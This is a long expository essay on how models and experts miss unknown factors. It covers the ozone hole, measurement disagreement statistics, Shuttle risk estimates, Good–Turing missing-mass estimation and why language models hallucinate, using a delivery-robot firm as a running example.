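NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978. The instruments recorded ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere. To convert this into an amount of ozone, the software had to assume how ozone varies with height, so the designers gave it 21 standard profiles drawn from earlier measurements, with totals from 200 to 650 units. The software flagged any reading far outside that range because it had no suitable profile for it. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) puts the lower cut-off at 180 units and writes that no observation had fallen below 200 before 1983.

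The delivery robot's software had to file a trench under "blocked". NASA's software could at least record that a reading did not fit.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that large amounts of ozone were disappearing over Antarctica each spring. The Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* explains that the Survey had monitored ozone since 1957–58 and that spring values had been falling since the mid-1970s.

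In the popular version of the story, NASA missed the ozone hole because its software rejected the evidence. In *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, scientists tell the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, then search the full record and find the same low values as Farman. In some retellings, the software even deletes the data.

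According to Bhartia and McPeters, the software kept the readings and the team noticed them before Farman published. Slow computers had left the processing about nine months behind, so the team did not process the data for October 1983 until June 1984 (Schmidt gives August). The software flagged a large share of the Antarctic readings. The team first suspected the ageing satellite, ruled that out, and looked for ground measurements to compare. The published figures from the South Pole were about 300 units, roughly double the satellite's, because the staff there had read the wrong channels on their instrument. This made the satellite appear to be wrong until October 1984, when the station sent new readings that agreed with it. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper came out in the meantime.

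Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he agreed that NASA had not deleted anything, but said that it had flagged about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters say that the NASA team found the problem within hours. They were defending their own group's work more than thirty years later, but the conference summary supports them on the main point, because the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared.

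Schmidt blames poor communication more than the algorithm, and good evidence supports this. In October 1983 Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre about readings of around 200 units and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. That centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there contacted the team that did. In 1984 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference. According to another comment on Schmidt's article, people at the conference told him to go back and check his instrument.

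But the expected range also contributed to the delay. The software had no profile for so little ozone, so the team could not simply trust the flagged values, and this made the false South Pole readings harder to dismiss. As a simple immediate fix, the team created lower profiles by continuing the trend from the 250-unit profile to the 200-unit one. For a 150-unit profile, for example, they subtracted the difference between those two profiles at each height from the 200-unit profile. Later measurements showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape at some heights, but the early maps of the hole were still roughly right.

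### What the error margins covered

An independent check should expose omissions that cannot be found from a model's own numbers, but in two of these cases the check was also wrong. The calculated age of the Sun supported Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the Earth's age, and faulty readings from the South Pole instrument contradicted the satellite's accurate ozone measurements.

Even an incomplete model can help measure what it leaves out, if there is a good way to check its results. Geologists now apply Kelvin's formula to the ocean floor, whose age they know from other evidence. The formula works well for most of the floor but fails near the volcanic ridges where new rock forms, because seawater circulating through the young rock carries heat away. England and colleagues explain that geophysicists use the size of the discrepancy to estimate how much water is flowing.

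Kelvin had no such check, and his stated ranges could not make up for it, because they allowed for a different gradient, melting point or conductivity but not for rock that flows. However much uncertainty the bomb designers allowed for in the active isotope, they still calculated as if the other isotope had no effect. NASA's software at least flagged readings it had no profile for, but the team could vouch for its accuracy only within the expected range of ozone. In each case the margin covered only the variables and values already in the model. Better measurements of those could narrow the margin, as they did for Kelvin between 1862 and 1897, without bringing it closer to the truth.

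## How often confident experts are wrong

Kelvin's age of the Earth and the predicted yield of Castle Bravo are famous because they were wrong. Historians have less reason to write about bombs that exploded roughly as predicted, or handbook melting points that later chemists confirmed. Three failures would be alarming if experts had made only ten confident estimates, but impressive if they had made ten million. Famous mistakes therefore show that capable people can leave out something decisive, but not how often they do.

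To find out how often confident experts are wrong, researchers have to choose claims by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then check all of them. They have come closest to this with physical measurements, where every published value carries a margin of error and someone usually repeats the measurement.

### The speed of light and the charge of the electron

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published 1986) compared old values of the constants of physics with much better modern ones. Physicists who compile recommended values are supposed to allow for every source of error, including those that a single laboratory might overlook. Yet in the paper's best-known case, the speed of light, the margin of error on the recommended value excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, according to *Cognitive Challenges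 in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP).

That is less bad than it sounds, because the margin was one standard deviation on each side, and even a correctly estimated margin of that width misses the true value about a third of the time. A value that stays wrong for 25 years is also a single error, however many textbooks repeat it. The size of the error is more troubling, since the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light in 1941, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin.

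*Escape from Zanzibar* describes how measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. It connects this with the bandwagon effect, in which an experimenter who gets an unexpected answer keeps looking for a mistake, while one who gets the expected answer tends to stop. Agreement between such experimenters is weaker evidence than agreement between experimenters who don't know what answer to expect.

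Errors also spread from one constant to another. In 1917 Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron with a stated error of about 0.1%, but it was 0.6% too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Other physicists used his value to calculate Planck's constant and Avogadro's number, so their results were wrong too. All three errors came from the same wrong figure, so they are better counted as one mistake than as three.

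Measurements of other quantities have improved more steadily. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes the Particle Data Group, which compiles the measured properties of particles, as seeing mostly "a dull progression toward greater precision" in its own records. The post disputes this by pointing to the zigzags in Henrion and Fischhoff's plots, but selected plots can't settle which pattern is more common.

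### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He took only quantities that researchers had measured independently at least five times. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

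If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4, the difference is 20, the combined uncertainty is 5, and their ratio, *z*, is 4. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the bell-shaped normal curve, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs. It would exceed 5, which physicists call a five-sigma disagreement, in about one pair in 1.75 million.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Pairs with *z* above 5 |
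|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Even in the best of these fields, five-sigma disagreements are tens of thousands of times more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The observed distributions have heavy tails, so errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. In nuclear physics, 3.3% of pairs of measurements disagree by more than 5 sigma, and 0.9% still disagree by more than 10. Under a normal distribution, the share would fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ between those two thresholds.

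Some of these disagreements come from blunders, and others from causes nobody had imagined. For the first five years that physicists ran a large collider near Geneva, they did not know that current leaking from a local electric railway was flowing along its vacuum pipe and disturbing the magnets. This affected their measurements of a particle's mass. Bailey points out that researchers look for such effects by varying the conditions and checking whether the result changes, but this rarely exposes an effect smaller than the uncertainty they already expect. It also fails if none of the variations alters the hidden cause.

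The laboratory comparisons, in which nobody knew the expected answer or the other laboratories' results, have the highest rate of disagreement. In physics, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, as we would expect from the bandwagon effect, so the physics figures probably understate the errors somewhat.

Experience with the kind of measurement seems to help a great deal. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, the tails were much closer to those of a normal distribution, but they were about as heavy as everyone else's when the same laboratories measured things like the mercury in a salmon. The figure for fundamental constants also calls for caution, since it covers only seven quantities, and one of them, Newton's gravitational constant, is notoriously hard to measure.

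### Medical practices that failed a test

In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, usually a new one. In 363, researchers tested a practice doctors already used. They found it no better than doing less, or than an older treatment, in 146 of these (40%), confirmed it in 138 (38%), and got inconclusive results in the other 79.

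*The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013) reports that many of the overturned heart treatments had rested on sound physiological reasoning or on observational studies. Doctors used stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, for patients with stable chest pain, and many expected them to prevent heart attacks. In a 2007 trial of 2,287 such patients, about 19% died or had a heart attack over the following years, whether they received drugs alone or drugs and a stent. A likely reason is that many heart attacks begin at a deposit that barely narrows the artery, so the narrowing, which scans showed accurately, was not the most important factor.

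A 40% reversal rate among tested practices doesn't mean that 40% of all medical practices are useless, because trials are expensive and researchers tend to run them on practices that somebody already doubts. Suppose 150 out of 1,000 established practices are useless. If researchers test 30% of the useless ones and 8% of the useful ones, they will reverse 45 practices and confirm 68. About 40% of the tested practices are then reversed, although only 15% of all practices are useless. Editors of leading journals may also prefer a surprising reversal to another confirmation. A bias in the other direction arises because useless practices that nobody doubts never get a trial, and doctors may refuse to withhold a treatment they strongly believe in.

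In 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists repeated 100 studies from three journals. Only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. But when Bailey compared effect sizes in the 87 pairs where this was possible, only 27 (31%) differed by more than two standard errors. The "failure rate" therefore depends on which measure is used, because a repeat can find a weaker effect that is not significant in its sample but still roughly agrees with the original.

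### Forecasts, including forecasts of AI

Experimenters have often asked people for a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The true value should fall outside 2% of these ranges, but in the studies that CCSP lists, it fell outside 5% to 50% of them. Professionals can do just as badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were especially prone to assigning high probabilities to false statements. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. They make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether each was right.

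People who forecast progress in AI get no such practice, and most of them have recently underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own forecasts, which were more ambitious than most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
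| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The heads of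 AI companies slightly overestimated the pace of progress, and what they predicted within six months has tended to take six to eighteen.

These misses don't establish an error rate, because all four measures in the table depend on how fast AI improves, and anyone who got that wrong would probably miss on all of them. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and guessed about halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also failed to see that a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

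The choice of forecasts can even reverse the direction of the error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, all predicted faster progress than occurred. Loud predictions are mostly bold, so a list of them will contain many that overshot. Todd's sample is broader and more useful for judging what informed people expected, although he chose the questions after seeing many of the answers.

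### Conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematicians can be certain of a statement once it is proved, but they often believe one for decades without a proof. In 2026, AI systems disproved several such conjectures, some of which mathematicians had believed much more strongly than others.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that in a suitable grid the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01, the number of pairs would stay below that power once *n* was large enough. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, and *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reports that the result is correct. OpenAI's researchers say that most mathematicians had assumed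 Erdős was right and had looked for a proof, according to the news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026). The company has an interest in making its result sound surprising, but its account is compatible with that of Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims. Bloom says the model kept going in directions that people would have thought not worth more of their time.

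Opinion on the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was less settled. It concerns formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another, such as one that replaces (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*², *y*). This formula leaves every small area the same size, and another polynomial formula, (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial formula stretches space by the same non-zero factor everywhere, some polynomial formula undoes it. Mathematicians had published several proofs that turned out to be faulty, and in 1997 the Dutch mathematician Arno van den Essen titled a paper on it *To Believe or Not to Believe*. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *AI και Μαθηματικά* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted counterexample overturned most versions of the conjecture and was short enough for a social media post.

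The third case concerns shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. Going from one corner of a cube to the opposite one takes three edges, which equals its six faces minus its three dimensions. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether this difference is always enough edges to get from any corner of a shape to any other. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that it isn't, and mathematicians turned to the weaker "polynomial Hirsch conjecture", that some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions is always enough. OpenAI released a disproof of this conjecture in November. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers had expected it to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way, so its failure is not a clear case of misplaced confidence. Huiberts also notes that the smallest counterexample the proof constructs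 has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, far too many for mathematicians to have found it by checking small cases.

Disproofs like these make better news than confirmations. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses two problems on which Kalai had run online collaborations years earlier. OpenAI's November release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and proved the sunflower conjecture, which concerns how large a collection of small sets can grow before some must overlap in a particular pattern. The problems AI has solved are also not a random sample of mathematics. Many of the best-known successes are on questions Erdős posed, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes those questions different. Nobody can yet say what share of widely believed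 conjectures are false, but the unit distance case shows that decades without a counterexample are weak evidence for a conjecture when most people were trying to prove it.

### From past theories to present ones

Some philosophers draw a much broader conclusion from past mistakes. In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful in their day but referred to things that don't exist, such as caloric, a fluid supposed to carry heat, and the ether. Others have turned his list into an argument known as the pessimistic induction:

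1. Many past theories made successful predictions and were still false.
2. Today's theories have the same kind of support, namely successful predictions.
3. So today's theories are probably false as well.

Laudan himself wanted only to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth, and a list of counterexamples is a reasonable way to do that. But he also guessed at a rate, without a count to support it, when he said that for every successful past theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen that we have given up.

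The philosopher Peter Lewis explained in 2001 why even a correct count of successful theories that proved false could mislead. Suppose that at some early date 950 of 1,000 theories are false, and that a tenth of the false theories and all 50 true ones make impressive predictions. Then 95 of the 145 successful theories, or 66%, are false. If science improves until only 400 of its 1,000 theories are false, the same test leaves 40 false theories among 640 successful ones, or 6%. The test excludes 90% of false theories in both periods, so a long list of successful but false theories from the first period is little evidence about the second. Lewis's argument blocks the induction from past science to present science, but it doesn't establish that today's science resembles the second period.

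Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) focuses on the theories scientists failed to think of, and relies less on counting the ones they discarded. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. As Stanford tells it, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, though that idea would have fitted his facts equally well. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best of the theories they had thought of while missing equally good ones, and that their successors have no reason to think themselves immune. This is the problem of unknown unknowns, applied to theories instead of variables. His argument is strongest where scientists reason by elimination about things they can't observe directly.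 It casts little doubt on the claim that blood circulates, because doctors can watch it happen.

Scientific realists, who defend current theories, reply that recent theories have survived far more testing. Ludwig Fahrbach estimated in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work had been done since 1950, whereas most of Laudan's examples date from before 1900. If successful theories still failed at the old rate, many should have been overturned in the past few decades, but the theories of atoms, evolution and the role of DNA have all survived. Moti Mizrahi, another critic of the induction, drew random samples of theories from reference works and found that most were still accepted.

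Both replies have weaknesses. Reference works favour theories that lasted, so Mizrahi's samples also have a selection problem. Scientists who share the same assumptions may do a great deal of work that barely tests them, and Stanford suspects that modern funding makes scientists less willing to explore unusual alternatives. Geologists abandoned the idea of fixed continents only in the 1960s, well inside Fahrbach's quiet period. Still, the realists are right that a theory thousands of people have tested in different ways is safer than one with a few successes, and Laudan's list does not refute this.

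Much of a theory also survives when scientists reject it. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects, using a theory in which light was a vibration of the ether. Physicists still use his equations, though they no longer believe in the ether. An engineer designing a lens needs only the equations, so for that purpose the failure rate is close to zero. Someone who asks what light is made of has much more reason to worry about Stanford's argument, though nobody can put a percentage on the risk of being wrong.

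### How wide the margins should have been

For measured quantities, past results allow an estimate of how far stated margins fall short. A 95% margin on the normal curve extends about two standard errors each way. To cover 95% of the differences Bailey found, it would have had to extend 3.5 standard errors in medical research, 3.7 in particle physics, 4.0 in nuclear physics, 7.2 for fundamental constants and 9.0 in comparisons between laboratories. A reader of a new result could therefore reasonably double its stated margin in the first three fields and multiply it by four or five in the other two. Margins from a laboratory with long experience of the same physical standard need much less correction.

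A fair estimate is that two in five established treatments fail when somebody doubts them enough to test them in a trial. The rate for treatments in general is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. A forecast of a fast-changing technology several years ahead should have a very wide range in both directions, since the median date specialists predicted for a famous mathematical result now looks about 28 years too late.

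The delivery robot's engineers make a different sort of claim when they treat their three variables as sufficient. Nobody has collected thousands of lists of variables like this and checked how many had a serious gap. The laboratory comparisons may be the closest parallel, because there too people worked without a known answer, and about one pair of results in eight disagreed by more than five standard errors. But the engineers also have to identify which quantities matter, which the laboratories did not, so counting the surprises their robots meet on the street would be a better guide to their own error rate.

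## Estimating what a model leaves out

The robot firm's engineers cannot name the variables missing from their list, but they may be able to estimate how much those variables matter. Past error rates suggest how far to trust a calculation, and a log of old incidents provides evidence about kinds of incident not yet recorded. The formulas are short, but each depends on an assumption that its user has to check some other way.

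### Allowing for a faulty argument

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe, *A* for "the argument is sound", and a vertical bar for "given that". The full chance is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

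If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it did, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For a stated risk of 10%, the same correction would make no practical difference.

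Ord and colleagues use records of past mistakes to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on correct doses. An argument can also fail in its background theory or in the model built on that theory. Ord and colleagues count Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory because he did not know about radioactivity, but it was a failure of the model because his main omission was convection.

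Their main example is a report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists calculated that the collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

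The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the accelerator started running. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

This episode also shows the formula's weak point, *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, and here the repaired argument gave a lower risk than the original. Retraction records help estimate the chance of a flaw, but no comparable record exists for the chance of disaster given a flaw. For the larger collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of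 disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a separate argument. Others could reasonably put that chance much lower.

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, provided that they don't share a mistake.

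### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

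An outsider could have corrected the managers' figure without knowing anything about rockets. Say there was a 10% chance that their analysis was wrong, and that the risk in that case was 1 in 100. Then

*P*(*X*) = 0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. According to *NASA's Space Shuttle By the Numbers*, the Shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, which is 1 in 68.

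| Risk per flight | Chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | about one in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (managers' figure, corrected) | just under 1% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 39% |

The corrected estimate removed most of the error but was still about 15 times too low, because both of the outsider's guesses were too generous to the managers. Feynman had better evidence for them. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and he thought special care might get the rate for a mature rocket a little below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two, so about 1 in 50 is a fairer estimate of the loss rate if the managers were wrong. To match the actual loss rate, the outsider would also have needed to put the chance that they were wrong at about 70%. That would have been reasonable, since the managers' own engineers disagreed with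 them by a factor of a thousand.

Feynman also directly estimated the risk from problems that nobody had found. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one more unexpected problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this comes to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The managers' figure for the engines, covering both known and unknown problems, was 1 in 100,000.

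NASA later used thirty years of experience to estimate how risky the early shuttle flights had been. collectSPACE, a space history site, reported a risk of loss of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, which ended with the loss of Challenger. If those estimates are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the previous 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them.

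Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used such comparisons to derive a rule of thumb. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known risks would have given. The ratio was about three for early Atlas rockets and ten for the Soviet Soyuz family. Nuclear reactors had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that a major study had predicted. For the Delta rocket, the true and calculated risks were almost the same, because its designers started from an older rocket and already knew from its failures which parts to replace. A firm with a new kind of machine could therefore multiply its calculated risk by three to ten, though this range is based on a few programmes and, for reactors, on three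 accidents.

### Counting the kinds seen once

A multiplier borrowed from rockets may not suit delivery robots, but the firm can also use its own incident log. Suppose the log holds 10,000 incidents, sorted into kinds such as "bin in the way" and "dog took the parcel", and 120 of these kinds have happened exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a completely new kind is then about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. In general,

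missing mass ≈ *N*₁/*N*,

where the missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds not yet observed, *N* is the number of observations, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared once. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how geneticists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

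The obvious check would fail. By definition, none of the incidents in the log belongs to an unrecorded kind, so counting past cases gives zero. The way round this is to pretend that one incident hasn't happened yet:

1. Take a log of ten incidents: five bins, three dogs, one trench and one street parade.
2. Remove one incident and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nine.
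3. A bin would not have been new, because four other bins remain, and neither would a dog. The trench and the parade would have been.
4. So two of the ten incidents would have come as a surprise, which is *N*₁/*N* = 20%.
5. If the incidents come independently from a source that doesn't change, the removed incident is no different from the next one. The chance that the next one is new is therefore also about 20%.

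*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that this leave-one-out method works for any question of this type, as long as removing one observation hardly changes which outcomes the question covers.

With 10,000 incidents the estimate is quite precise. If another 40 kinds have appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way. But that margin holds only if the source stays the same. An estimate from a log that the firm kept from May to September may be excellent for next July's surprises but poor for January's.

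The estimate also depends on how the clerk sorts the incidents. If "brown dog took the parcel" and "black dog took the parcel" count as different kinds, *N*₁ goes up, and if everything counts as "obstacle", it falls to zero. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) bounds the error of a version that works with near matches, under any rule for nearness, but the user still has to choose the rule. The 1.2% also measures frequency, not harm, so the new kinds of incident might all be harmless, or one of them might kill a pedestrian.

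Very small missing masses are also hard to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without some assumption about the source, no estimator can reliably come within a given percentage of the true missing mass. If every kind in the log has appeared at least twice, the formula gives zero, although the true figure could be one in 20,000.

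### Why language models invent birthdays

In May 2025 researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI (and not the mathematician who ran the collaborations on the Hirsch and sunflower problems). They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such mistakes with Turing's estimate:

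1. A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. If it learns this well, it is "calibrated", which roughly means that it makes confident statements about as often as the text does.
2. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can know one only if it was in the training text.
3. The share of birthday statements that appear exactly once estimates how often more text of the same kind would give a birthday the model has never met.
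4. A calibrated model states unfamiliar birthdays about that often, and it is nearly always wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 20%, *m* = 364, *N* = 100 million and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 90%, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

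Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already linked hallucination to the missing mass in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but their analysis didn't allow for models that can answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper's basic bound is also uninformative once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

The theorem covers only models that have been trained to imitate text and have had no further training. A program that looked up birthdays in a table and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a birthday, but it would not be calibrated. Developers can push a model in that direction with further training. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a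 guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. Abstaining then scores better on average than making up a date, but the missing mass stays the same.

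### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the robots have made 1,000 deliveries without injuring anyone. If the true injury rate is *p* per delivery, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the firm can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, which is about 5%. The statistician James Hanley publicised this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. They advised using it for more than 30 trials.

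For the 24 Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 12% for the chance of a loss on each flight. The absence of losses was therefore compatible even with NASA's later estimate of 1 in 9. NASA would have needed 300,000 consecutive flights without a loss to support its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 in this way.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, so a thousand summer deliveries put no limit on the chance of failure in frost. The rule also counts each trial only as a failure or a non-failure, which can waste information. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials treated those flights as successes and argued that erosion through a third of a ring left a safety factor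 of three. Feynman replied that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, because the designers had not expected any.

Adding several of these limits together exaggerates the danger. Suppose each of three parts has passed 300 trials. The limit for each is 1%, and adding them gives 3% for the whole machine. But if the combined rate were 3%, the chance of all three parts having clean records would be only about 1 in 8,000. A combined rate of 1% already lowers that chance to 5%, so 1% is the proper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this build-up of pessimism.

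A cautious limit can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose an established operation kills 1% of patients and a new one has killed none of its first 200. The limit for the new operation is 1.5%, so it looks more dangerous. But a surgeon who began by treating every death rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.5%, and would choose the new operation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using everything one knows to form a best estimate, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". However, the surgeon's starting assumption is also debatable, and with so few patients it affects the estimate considerably.

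### Leaving room for "something else"

Once the engineers have estimated the probability of unlisted events, they need to make room for it in the model, because "clear" and "blocked" already use up all the probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of adding a "catch-all" hypothesis for everything nobody has thought of, which he proposed in 1970. The engineers might give 95% to "clear" and "blocked" together and 5% to "something else".

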